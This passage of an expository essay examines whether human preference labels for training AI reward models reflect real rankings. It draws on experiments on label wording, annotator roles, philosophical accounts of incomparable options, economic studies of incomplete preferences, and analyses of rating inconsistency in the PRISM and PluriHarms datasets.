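Showing people the number and teaching them to calculate it had clear effects for both partial return and regret. When people had to apply the method to a new game, only the partial return training had a clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out, and participants in that group reported more difficulty concentrating. Rewording the question produced a statistically significant shift towards partial return, but not towards regret. People who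 saw the neutral question already went by regret about 70% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

The team repeated the rewording with ten people per group in a version of the game where tunnels send the van to random places. The question about decision-making did not bring labels significantly closer to regret, and the share that matched fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both what the van had collected and where it ended up. It did not significantly do so, but by one statistical measure it moved people towards regret. Small changes in wording can thus alter labels in ways researchers did not expect.

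A survey at the end of the teaching experiment is perhaps the most direct evidence for the view that a label answers only the question asked. The researchers had told participants that the better route was always the one that scored higher on the criterion they had learned, and asked how often they agreed, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average answer was 6.3 among people who had learned regret and 4.2 among those who had learned partial return. Three-quarters of the partial-return group's labels still followed the criterion, so many of those labels must have recorded what participants had learned to look for rather than which route they thought was better.

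These experiments are small, and the researchers discarded a lot of data. In the first rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results also apply to chatbots only by analogy. Developers usually treat a chatbot's reply as a single decision, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say effectively removes the difference between the two criteria. The difference could return when an assistant works through a long task and annotators compare parts of the work. An annotator might then prefer the half-finished program that already does more, or the one a better programmer would have written by that stage.

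People's labels may also depend on what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who believed that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms. Such a person is answering the question "What should the machine learn from me?", even if the question on the form is different.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

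A question can specify an aspect without specifying whose standard the annotator should apply. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, they judge cases the designers have no time for, and should answer as the designers would. In the evidence model, their judgments are evidence about something else, which may be a fact (such as whether a claim is true) or a community's views (such as what most people find offensive). In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

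Suppose three annotators must judge whether answer A about the mole is harmful. One considers whether the company would object to an assistant that lists melanoma among the possible causes. Another, a nurse, considers whether people who read such answers tend to put off seeing a doctor. The third, chosen at random from the population, considers how much risk the public should accept in exchange for frank medical information. All three might label the answer harmful, even though each would be answering a different question.

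Designers who disagree with a label should also respond differently in each case. According to Coyne, they can simply overrule annotators whose job is to extend the designers' judgment. If the annotators are giving evidence, the designers have reason to reconsider their own belief. If the annotators have authority, the designers have reason to follow the decision even if they still think it wrong, though he adds that this authority can be limited. He suggests that asking someone which output they prefer can be an invitation to decide rather than a request for evidence. A label given in response to such an invitation resembles a vote, and it is less clear that it reports a ranking at all.

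Coyne classes InstructGPT mainly as extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He places Anthropic's data under evidence. Anthropic let workers interpret the terms, did not filter them by how far they agreed, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". He also reads the Sparrow rules as asking for evidence, since a rater can detect whether a reply breaks a rule. But DeepMind chose the rules, so a rater can correctly report that a reply gives financial advice without thinking it wrong to do so. His examples of authority include jury learning, a method that lets developers decide which groups' labels should determine the result and in what proportions.

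Vague instructions can leave an annotator's role unclear. Coyne argues that an InstructGPT contractor could take "helpful, truthful, and harmless" to mean the company's policy, the community's standards or their own sense of the words, and might be unable to say which they had used. Labels from different annotators, or from the same annotator on different days, would then mix all three interpretations, which he calls fragmentation. He thinks that most instructions in the field have similar problems and that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

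He does not measure how often this happens, and he calls for research on how instructions affect annotators. The InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey all found the task clear, but they could still have understood it differently from one another. They also shared a chat room with the researchers, which would have pushed them towards the researchers' standard. Anthropic had a similar channel, and Coyne criticises it for diluting the workers' independent judgment with the company's.

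His remedy is to divide annotation into separate dimensions and choose a role for each. People with relevant knowledge could give evidence about whether a medicine's dose is correct, and the designers could decide whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral. A representative group could decide whether the assistant should take a stance on a political controversy. He admits that this leaves open how much weight each dimension should get.

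### Whether annotators can keep to one aspect

This view assumes that annotators can keep to the question they are asked. An annotator who finds A's account of melanoma alarming may unintentionally mark it down for helpfulness. The helpfulness label is then closer to an overall verdict. The criteria in *Safe RLHF-V* repeat several times that raters must ignore safety, which suggests that raters don't do so naturally.

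Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. This seems to answer the objection, because if workers had considered safety when judging helpfulness, one might expect the two sets of labels to agree more.

But the workers were judging different conversations. Even if they had ignored the wording and given overall verdicts throughout, they would mostly have favoured full answers when someone wanted help with a document, and refusals when someone wanted help with a robbery. A model trained only on the document conversations would learn to reward full answers and get the robbery conversations badly wrong. The result would look much the same whether workers judged one aspect at a time or the whole reply. To tell the two apart, researchers need separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness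 on the same pairs, which PKU-SafeRLHF provides.

Even then, a correlation between the two judgments would be hard to interpret. Let h be how helpful an annotator would find an answer if they managed to ignore safety, and s how safe they find it. Suppose that the helpfulness rating they actually give is

h + λs,

where λ is the weight that safety has in spite of the instructions. If h and s are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the helpfulness and safety ratings is λ/√(1 + λ²), which is about 0.45 when λ is one half. But the correlation could also be 0.45 with λ at zero, simply because helpful answers tend to be safe ones. Researchers would have to hold one aspect fixed and vary the other.

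The driving experiments come close to this, because the researchers could calculate both quantities exactly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path had better immediate outcomes, people still favoured routes that left the van in a good position for later, a consideration the question was meant to exclude. That influence was much weaker among people who saw the partial return on screen or had learned to calculate it. The objection is therefore right about single-sentence instructions, but training and better information can help people keep to one criterion, at least when it is a number they can work out. Annotators judging helpfulness have no such number, and a later study suggests that they use a good deal of discretion when applying principles.

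Some aspects may also be impossible to separate, however well annotators are trained. A person who asks for help with a bank robbery could get an answer that is very useful to them and dangerous to others, so a rater can judge its helpfulness without considering safety. In the mole example, the person at risk is the one asking. If A's long list of harmless causes leads the user to put off seeing a doctor, the answer is less safe and has also failed to help. A rater who ignores safety as instructed has to leave out part of what "helpful" ordinarily means, so their label measures helpfulness only as the form defines it.

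## The view that some pairs have no ranking to report

An annotator may read both answers about the mole carefully, understand the question, and still reach no verdict. The form requires a click anyway, so the annotator clicks A.

Some philosophers and economists explain such cases by the values at stake. A is more informative and B is safer, and perhaps no amount of thought would combine the two values into an overall ranking. Survey researchers and psychologists focus on the annotator, who may not have formed a preference between such answers before being asked for one.

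### The small-improvement test

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of conflicting values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Raz, we can tell that two options are incomparable, or incommensurable, if a third option could be better than one of them but not better than the other. For instance, someone may think that neither a career in law nor a career as a clarinettist is better than the other. A slightly higher salary would improve the legal career but probably wouldn't settle the choice.

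Philosophers now call this the small-improvement test. Suppose the annotator ranks neither A nor B higher. The developers correct a muddled sentence about biopsies in A, and the annotator agrees that the new version, A+, is better than A. If A and B had been equally good, anything better than A, including A+, would also be better than B. But the annotator still ranks neither A+ nor B higher, so A and B were not equally good. No set of scores fits these judgments, because giving B the same score as both A and A+ would make A and A+ equal too.

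In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, a slightly larger contribution would not have decided the matter.

In Raz's view, reasons can make several options acceptable without determining which to choose, and the person then simply chooses. He did not think such choices were unimportant or irrational. If his view is right, a click on A may show only that the annotator found A acceptable.

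Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), agrees that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, but thinks the two may still be comparable. She calls this fourth relation being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not clearly be more creative than Mozart, so they aren't equal. But Mozart is more creative than a terrible sculptor, whom she calls Talentlessi. Chang considers a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. She finds it implausible that one small step could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

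One could build the same series for the mole, starting with a one-line version of A that is clearly worse than B and adding one fact at a time. Critics point out that arguments from small steps are unreliable, since similar reasoning would show that nobody goes bald by losing hairs one at a time. The dispute makes little difference for a reward model, because parity doesn't fit on a single scale any better than incomparability does. But an annotator who judges two answers to be on a par has at least reached a verdict, and the forced choice discards it.

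### Several acceptable weightings

Economists have studied what remains of utility theory without the completeness axiom, the assumption that people can rank any two options. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), doubted that the axiom describes people accurately and found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes his question about someone who can't rank two options: "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

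Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, one can still give every option a number so that preferred options always get higher numbers. But an option may have a higher number without being preferred. A reward model could therefore match every ranking an annotator has and still order pairs that the annotator cannot rank.

Later work replaced the single number with a set of utility functions, each a different way of scoring the options. In the version Nielsen and Rigotti give, applied here to answers,

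A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set.

If some functions favour A and others B, the person has no ranking. Take the annotator who rated A 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and B 5 and 7. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness:

u(A) = 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

u(B) = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w.

A beats B when w is above 0.4. If the annotator thinks any weight from one third to two thirds is reasonable, neither answer is better. Suppose A+, the version of A with the corrected sentence, has a helpfulness score of 8.2. A+ beats B when w is above about 0.385, so there are still reasonable weights at which B wins. A's helpfulness would have to rise above 9 for it to win at every reasonable weight, so only a large enough improvement settles the comparison.

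Wang adopts a similar model from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person in this position to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Each juror stands for a ranking the person could reasonably adopt. Incomparability is different from disagreement between people, because a group of ethicists could agree on every value at stake, agree that no exact set of weights is correct, and therefore agree that the options are incomparable.

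A person may also know how much weight to give each consideration but lack precise beliefs about the consequences. Suppose an annotator thinks that between 5% and 30% of readers would put off seeing a doctor after reading A. B may be better if the share is 30%, and A may be better if it is 5%. Economists call this imprecise beliefs, as opposed to imprecise tastes. Better information could narrow the range of beliefs, but it might not settle how much weight to give frankness.

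### From incomparable options to preference data

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues brought these ideas to AI training in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call incomparable pairs "preferential gaps" and give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate standards, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides. Some pairs may remain unranked after the second stage, but the person must still act. A preference label records that final choice, but developers treat it as the person's overall ranking of the options.

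Wang used the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona to argue that a person's pick doesn't reveal whether they had a preference. A conflict between aspects doesn't show that a pair has no ranking. For example, an answer that elegantly tells the user not to worry is better written than B but less safe, and B is still obviously the better answer. Even evenly split choices could come from incomparability, uncertainty or equality.

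What such a pair does to the training data depends on how people pick. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suppose that someone forced to choose settles on a weight for the occasion, which varies around an average from one choice to the next. Let d₁ be A's lead over B in helpfulness and d₂ its lead in harmlessness, with a negative number where B is ahead. If the weight on helpfulness has average t and standard deviation τ, and τ is small, then

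P(A over B) ≈ Φ([t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|]),

where Φ turns its argument into a probability between 0 and 1, much as the logistic function does. For the mole, d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −2. With t at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the annotator chooses A 84% of the time. Now take an answer that beats B by half a point on both aspects. Its weighted lead is the same as A's, half a point, but it wins every time, because no choice of weights favours B.

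The person in this model makes no mistakes about either aspect. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a system with a single utility function will still treat the person's choices as errors, and that the apparent error is larger when the aspects conflict. The Bradley–Terry model will rate A as only modestly better than B and the other answer as far better, although the difference comes from how much the two aspects disagree.

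### Whether one answer is better anyway

Some philosophers reply that one answer is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the annotator can't tell which. The small-improvement test does not rule this out. Someone who doesn't know whether A is better than B will usually not know whether A+ is better than B either, since they learn little about the size of the original difference from seeing a sentence corrected. Wang, who rejects this reply, describes it as a minority position and thinks that Sartre's student would find his choice hard even with perfect knowledge of the consequences. A defender can answer that the student still wouldn't know how much each consequence matters.

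On this view, a forced label is a guess about a fact, so hiring people who know more should help. A dermatologist's label for the pair about the mole should be more reliable than a layperson's. Collecting more labels should also help, except against errors that annotators share, such as a tendency to give caution too little weight.

John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), argues that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. He holds one option, B, fixed and gradually improves the other, A. A is clearly worse than B at the start and clearly better at the end. Between these points, there is a range where neither seems better. Raz would say that "A is better than B" is false throughout this range. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, as "this is red" may be for a reddish-orange patch of paint.

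Broome thinks the edges of the zone are unlikely to be sharp. If they are blurred, then near the upper edge it should be a borderline case whether A is better than B, while it is false that B is better than A. But Broome holds that when one comparison is false and the reverse isn't, the reverse must be true. A would then be better than B, so the case would not be borderline. He concludes that both comparisons are vague throughout the zone. Most of his critics reject the step from "not false" to "true", because a claim can have more in its favour than its opposite and still not be true.

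If Broome is right, an annotator who is forced to choose gives "better" a precise meaning for that choice. Two annotators can make it precise in different ways and choose different answers without either making an error. Developers then learn from the labels how people use a vague word in a borderline case, rather than which answer is better. A reward model trained on these labels will be more precise than the judgments behind them. Forced labels can't show whether Raz or Broome is right, since both would expect annotators to split over the pair.

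A different reply is that the ranking is missing at first but people can supply it. Wang and Chang both think that people with no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. The annotator might decide that frankness matters more to them than reassurance, and click on A for that reason. The label would then reflect a real ranking, though one that did not exist before the question was asked. If the annotator has adopted a general view about frankness, they should apply it to the next medical question too, but they might not if they have only made up their mind about this mole.

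People who settle each pair separately can also contradict themselves. Suppose A+ is plainly better than A, and an annotator picks A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday. Each choice is reasonable if the answers in each pair are incomparable. But together with the judgment that A+ is better than A, the choices form a circle, which no set of scores can represent.

### Experiments that let people decline to rank

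Economists have tested how often people lack a ranking by giving them a way to say so. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online and showed them pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was, and another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. For each of 50 pairs, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". Subjects also compared the same pairs without the last two options.

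The payment scheme resembles reward modelling. In the main version, the researchers used each subject's answers to estimate a utility function, then took a pair of gambles the subject had not seen and paid out the one with the higher estimated utility. They told subjects that pairs marked "don't know" would not be used in the estimate. Subjects therefore had a reason to answer "don't know" when their choice would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

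Of Nielsen and Rigotti's 639 subjects, 39% declined to rank at least one pair. Those subjects declined in about 7% of their comparisons, and the rate across all subjects was about 3%. The result supports the view that some pairs have no ranking to report, but also suggests that such pairs are uncommon in simple choices. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in experiments like theirs.

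Subjects also seem to have used "don't know" and "exactly the same" differently. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% "don't know". In other pairs, they tended to answer "exactly the same" when the payoffs were similar and "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart. Wang has doubts about adding an "incommensurable" option to labelling forms, arguing that most people would need conceptual training to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference. This result is some evidence against those doubts, because the subjects could distinguish indifference from having no answer without such training.

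The answer "I don't know how I rank" describes both incomparability and ignorance, however, so the responses may not distinguish the two. In a follow-up with 200 new subjects, Nielsen and Rigotti withheld some payoffs and hid others in needlessly complicated arithmetic. The share of subjects who declined to give a ranking at least once rose to 76%. The researchers take this as a sign that people decline when they should, but it also shows that people use the option when they lack information.

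Two of their results suggest that ignorance about the event was not the main reason subjects declined in the original experiment. Among subjects who said they were certain how likely a verb was, 36% still declined at least once, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the researchers told other groups the exact probability, 37% declined at least once, almost the same as before. The researchers favour imprecise tastes as the remaining explanation, although subjects might instead have had definite tastes that they could not identify.

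Forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. About 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict rankings when people could decline, or 3.3% when violations involving "exactly the same" are included. Subjects reversed 14% of their strict rankings when they saw the same pair in the forced version. The pairs that many people reversed were also the ones that many others declined to rank, with correlations above 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of, in which case 98% of subjects had incomplete preferences. They acknowledge that random variation in choice could also produce reversals, so 98% is better read as an upper limit.

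Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found something similar with ordinary goods. They asked people at the University of St Andrews to choose from every possible set of two to five headsets. One group had to choose each time, while another could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end, for a fee of £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other. Changing an earlier choice cost more. People who could defer generally made more consistent choices when they did choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% of subjects in an earlier version of the study used the option to defer.

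The first headset experiment let people try the headsets before their final decision, so some may have paid to learn more. The second gave them no new information, which makes that explanation less likely. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that the forced group became more consistent over the session, which fits the idea that people can complete their rankings by thinking about them.

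The share of people found to have incomplete preferences varies with the method. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects behaved as though they had incomplete preferences over uncertain prospects. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) shows how much the results depend on the options a form provides. He let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from sets of gift cards, and they chose both items in 16% of pairs. He interprets choosing everything as indifference because he assumes that people's preferences are complete. Without that assumption, some of those choices may mean that the subjects found the gift cards incomparable.

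All of these experiments concern gambles and consumer goods. Two answers about a mole differ in many more ways than two gambles with two payoffs each, and Nielsen and Rigotti expect more complex options to produce more gaps. But many pairs of AI answers are easy to rank, so the 3% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI training.

### Answers from people who have no view

The gaps considered so far arise when people care about several things. The political scientist Philip Converse described a different case in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

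On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, Converse found that agreement between a person's answers hardly fell as the gap between interviews grew from two years to four. This fits a population in which some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If 30% have a fixed opinion and 70% answer at random, agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%, over any interval. If people were changing their minds instead, agreement should fall with time. For example, if everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides between interviews, 65% would give the same answer after two years, but only about 55% after four (0.65² + 0.35²).

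Converse called the random answers non-attitudes and thought people gave them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen challenged this explanation in 1975, arguing that vague survey questions could make people with stable opinions give unstable answers. His argument is close to the defence of preference labels as noisy reports, and we can't tell from unstable answers alone which account is right.

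An annotator who has no opinion about how an assistant should discuss moles, and clicks on A to finish the job, has expressed a non-attitude, which is not evidence of any view about information or safety. Averaging many such clicks gives an even split at best, or a preference for whichever answer was easiest to click, such as the one on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues expect non-attitudes mainly where the content gives people nothing to prefer, as with routine greetings, or where the question is abstract and unfamiliar.

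### Preferences put together on the spot

Psychologists found that people's answers can also vary systematically with how they are asked for a preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs. In one well-known pair, the safe gamble gave a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, and the risky one gave an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16. Both carried a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the risky gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

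Most of these reversals went one way, whereas random answers would produce them in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it, usually too little, while someone choosing between gambles focuses more on the chance of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued more generally that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever the task makes prominent.

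An annotator who has just read a warning about overconfident medical advice may choose B, and the same annotator may choose A after reading a complaint about evasive chatbots. Both choices show what the annotator weighed, though neither reports a ranking that existed beforehand. From labels collected in both conditions, developers could learn that this person cares about safety and information, and that the context affects how much, which they could not learn from labels that express non-attitudes.

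Ghafouri and colleagues treat constructed preferences as partial evidence of what people value and non-attitudes as none. They accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, developers can defensibly train on this as a weak preference. They object to treating it the same way as random clicks, or as choices that depend on irrelevant features such as presentation order. They test for such instability in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They concede that the categories overlap. An annotator may have a considered view of one part of an answer and no view of the rest.

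### Telling the cases apart

Researchers could distinguish incomparability from indifference and non-attitudes by asking the same annotator several related questions. The table shows the answers to expect in each state, where A++ is a much improved version of A.

| Comparison | Indifferent between A and B | Finds A and B incomparable | Has no view about such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | Neither | Neither | Neither, or a random pick |
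| A+ with A | A+ | A+ | Neither, or a random pick |
| A+ with B | A+ | Neither | Neither, or a random pick |
| A++ with B | A++ | A++ | Neither, or a random pick |

The comparison of A+ with A matters because an annotator who doesn't notice the improvement will seem to pass the small-improvement test. The improvement should also concern the medical content, because somebody with no view about the content can still spot a spelling mistake and would then seem to have a preference.

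Failing to notice small differences can produce the same answers as incomparability. Suppose an annotator has a complete ranking but notices only differences of more than one point, and scores A at 5.0, B at 5.6 and A+ at 6.2. They can tell that A+ is better than A but can't tell either from B. A third version noticeably better than A+ would have to score above 7.2, so the annotator would see that it beats B. If someone can rank all three versions of A but can't rank any of them against B, missing small differences doesn't fully explain their answers, unless very different answers are harder to compare than similar ones.

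To test for ignorance, researchers could tell the annotator how often people with such moles turn out to have melanoma, and how readers respond to answers like A. If the annotator can then rank the pair, a lack of knowledge was at least part of what prevented a ranking before. To detect a constructed preference, researchers could vary the wording or the order of the answers and see whether the choice changes in a predictable direction.

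Some of this is possible even with forced choices, if the same person labels each pair many times. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the annotator chooses A over B 84% of the time and A+ over B only about 88% of the time, although the same annotator would choose A+ over A every time. The Bradley–Terry model can't produce this pattern, because it implies that an answer that always beats A should almost always beat B too. The pattern would show that the annotator's weights vary from one choice to the next, but not whether some particular weight is correct and the annotator keeps missing it.

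## Whether labels are stable and follow the considerations they should

An annotator with a settled overall ranking of the two answers about the mole should usually give the same label a week later, and should rarely choose an answer that is worse in every respect that matters. Researchers have tested both predictions. If either failed, that would count against the view that labels express overall rankings. Confirming both wouldn't establish the view, because an annotator who only judges which answer is more informative can be just as stable.

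### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues needed data in which one person had judged the same thing more than once. The most widely used datasets rarely contain such repeated judgements, so the team chose two collections of ratings on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people from a range of cultures talked to AI models and rated the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were.

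Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so the researchers don't think a few careless annotators caused the inconsistency.

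The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the researchers matched pairs by prompt, but annotators rated the replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had the same reply. In the others, an annotator with a stable ranking could have rated the replies differently because one was better. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix to the paper, about 54% to 55% were inconsistent, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If annotators were reacting to small differences between prompts, closer matching should have lowered that rate, so most of the variation in that pool probably comes from the replies.

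The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the seven differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it holds about its pupils. Annotators rated the first 28 on average and the second 51. A 15-point gap between an annotator's ratings of these two prompts is a sign that the annotator read them carefully.

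The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. On these, 29.2% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of the ratings scored the milder prompt at least 15 points more harmful than the worse one. These rates are still substantial, and they are the paper's best evidence that harm ratings depend on wording.

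Collecting more ratings would average out some of this instability but not all of it, as two of the equivalent pairs show. One pair is two requests for help finding weaknesses in an app. More than a fifth of annotators rated the two versions over 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some people rated the first version higher and others the second. The other pair is two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated them 100 and 0, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Here the wording shifted ratings in a shared direction, so more ratings would not remove its effect.

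The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns, and an annotator might have a reason for finding one of these worse. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that any difference in wording could be meaningful, and that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. They also surveyed 15 new participants using two pairs of reworded prompts. The rewording had a statistically significant effect on one pair but not the other, and two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

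### The 44 repeated cases

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, reply and model. That left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. They then sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | One annotator's ratings of the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
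| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers think the annotator noticed a different quality each time. They couldn't find a comparable reason to rate a greeting 10 one time and 100 another. In the artefact cases, they suspect the annotator hadn't read the reply properly.

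The percentages are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The selection also excludes anyone who has no view but always answers 50.

The classification also depends heavily on what the conversation was about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and so were seven of the eight factual ones. None of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, values or writing tasks were. Some such pattern was bound to appear, because Ghafouri and colleagues had used the type of content to help decide the category, assuming that people are unlikely to hold real preferences about greetings. They nevertheless take the pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers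 might sort borderline cases differently and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

It's hard to see what stable ranking could produce ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. Such cases favour the view that some labels don't express a ranking. But conflicting values aren't the cause here, and developers could avoid much of the problem by not asking people to rate greetings.

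Another reason for caution in applying these results to preference labels is that a rating can change without changing the choice. Suppose an annotator gives the blunt answer about the mole 80 and the cautious one 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday, when in a worse mood. Both ratings have fallen by 20 points, enough to count as inconsistent, but the annotator would choose the blunt answer on both days. The choice can also change when neither rating moves enough to count as inconsistent. If the ratings are 70 and 68, a three-point drop in the first reverses the choice.

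### Making the same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly tests whether people repeat their choices. Ten of its participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 comparisons, or 68%. Choosing one of the five buttons at random would have favoured the same answer 40% of the time, since two buttons favoured each answer and the fifth meant "about the same".

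The participants' choices therefore reflected a good deal of lasting preference, but the 68% match rate has more than one possible explanation. If we ignore ties, participants may have had a stable ranking of every pair and followed it 80% of the time, which gives a 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% chance of matching choices. Or they may have had a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and chosen at random in the other 64%, which gives a chance of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, also 68%.

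The first calculation matches random utility theory, and the second assumes that most pairs have no ranking. A third session wouldn't distinguish them, because both imply that 52% of the comparisons would come out the same way all three times. Over four sessions the figures differ slightly, at 41% for the first and 44% for the second, so it would take many repeated labels from the same people to tell which account is closer to the truth.

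The finding that strong preferences were more stable than slight ones is based on only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences from ten people. After three days, they repeated 34 of the strong ones and 17 of the slight ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even among the strong preferences, about a quarter were not repeated. The pairs were also atypical, because a language model had picked, from 100 candidate pairs per participant, the 15 where access to memory made the most substantial difference.

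### Removing inconsistent annotators

Instability would do limited damage if it only made ratings less precise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it also biases them. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings.

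A ratio well below 1 means the annotator gave more similar ratings to prompts on one theme than to prompts in general, while a ratio of about 1 means the theme made no difference. Most annotators' average ratio was below 1.

Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators above the median did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and recording whether the majority rated a prompt above 50. According to the paper, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed this majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how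 these counts lead to 18.6%.

The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from nearly harmless to very dangerous. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another gives all five a 90. If their other ratings vary by similar amounts, the first annotator will score as more inconsistent, although they may have distinguished between the prompts more carefully. The first annotator's average is also lower, at 50 against 90, so the measure can produce a link between inconsistency and leniency even if every annotator would repeat every rating exactly.

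The same explanation could account for the changed verdicts. If people with low ratios are stricter, a panel drawn from them will call more prompts harmful. The changed verdicts therefore show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the removed ratings were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

They also tried to predict the ratios from annotators' age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, with almost no success. The ratios varied more between themes than between people. This could be because people's views are less settled on some subjects than on others, or because some themes contain a wider mix of prompts.

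### Whether a richer model of noise is enough

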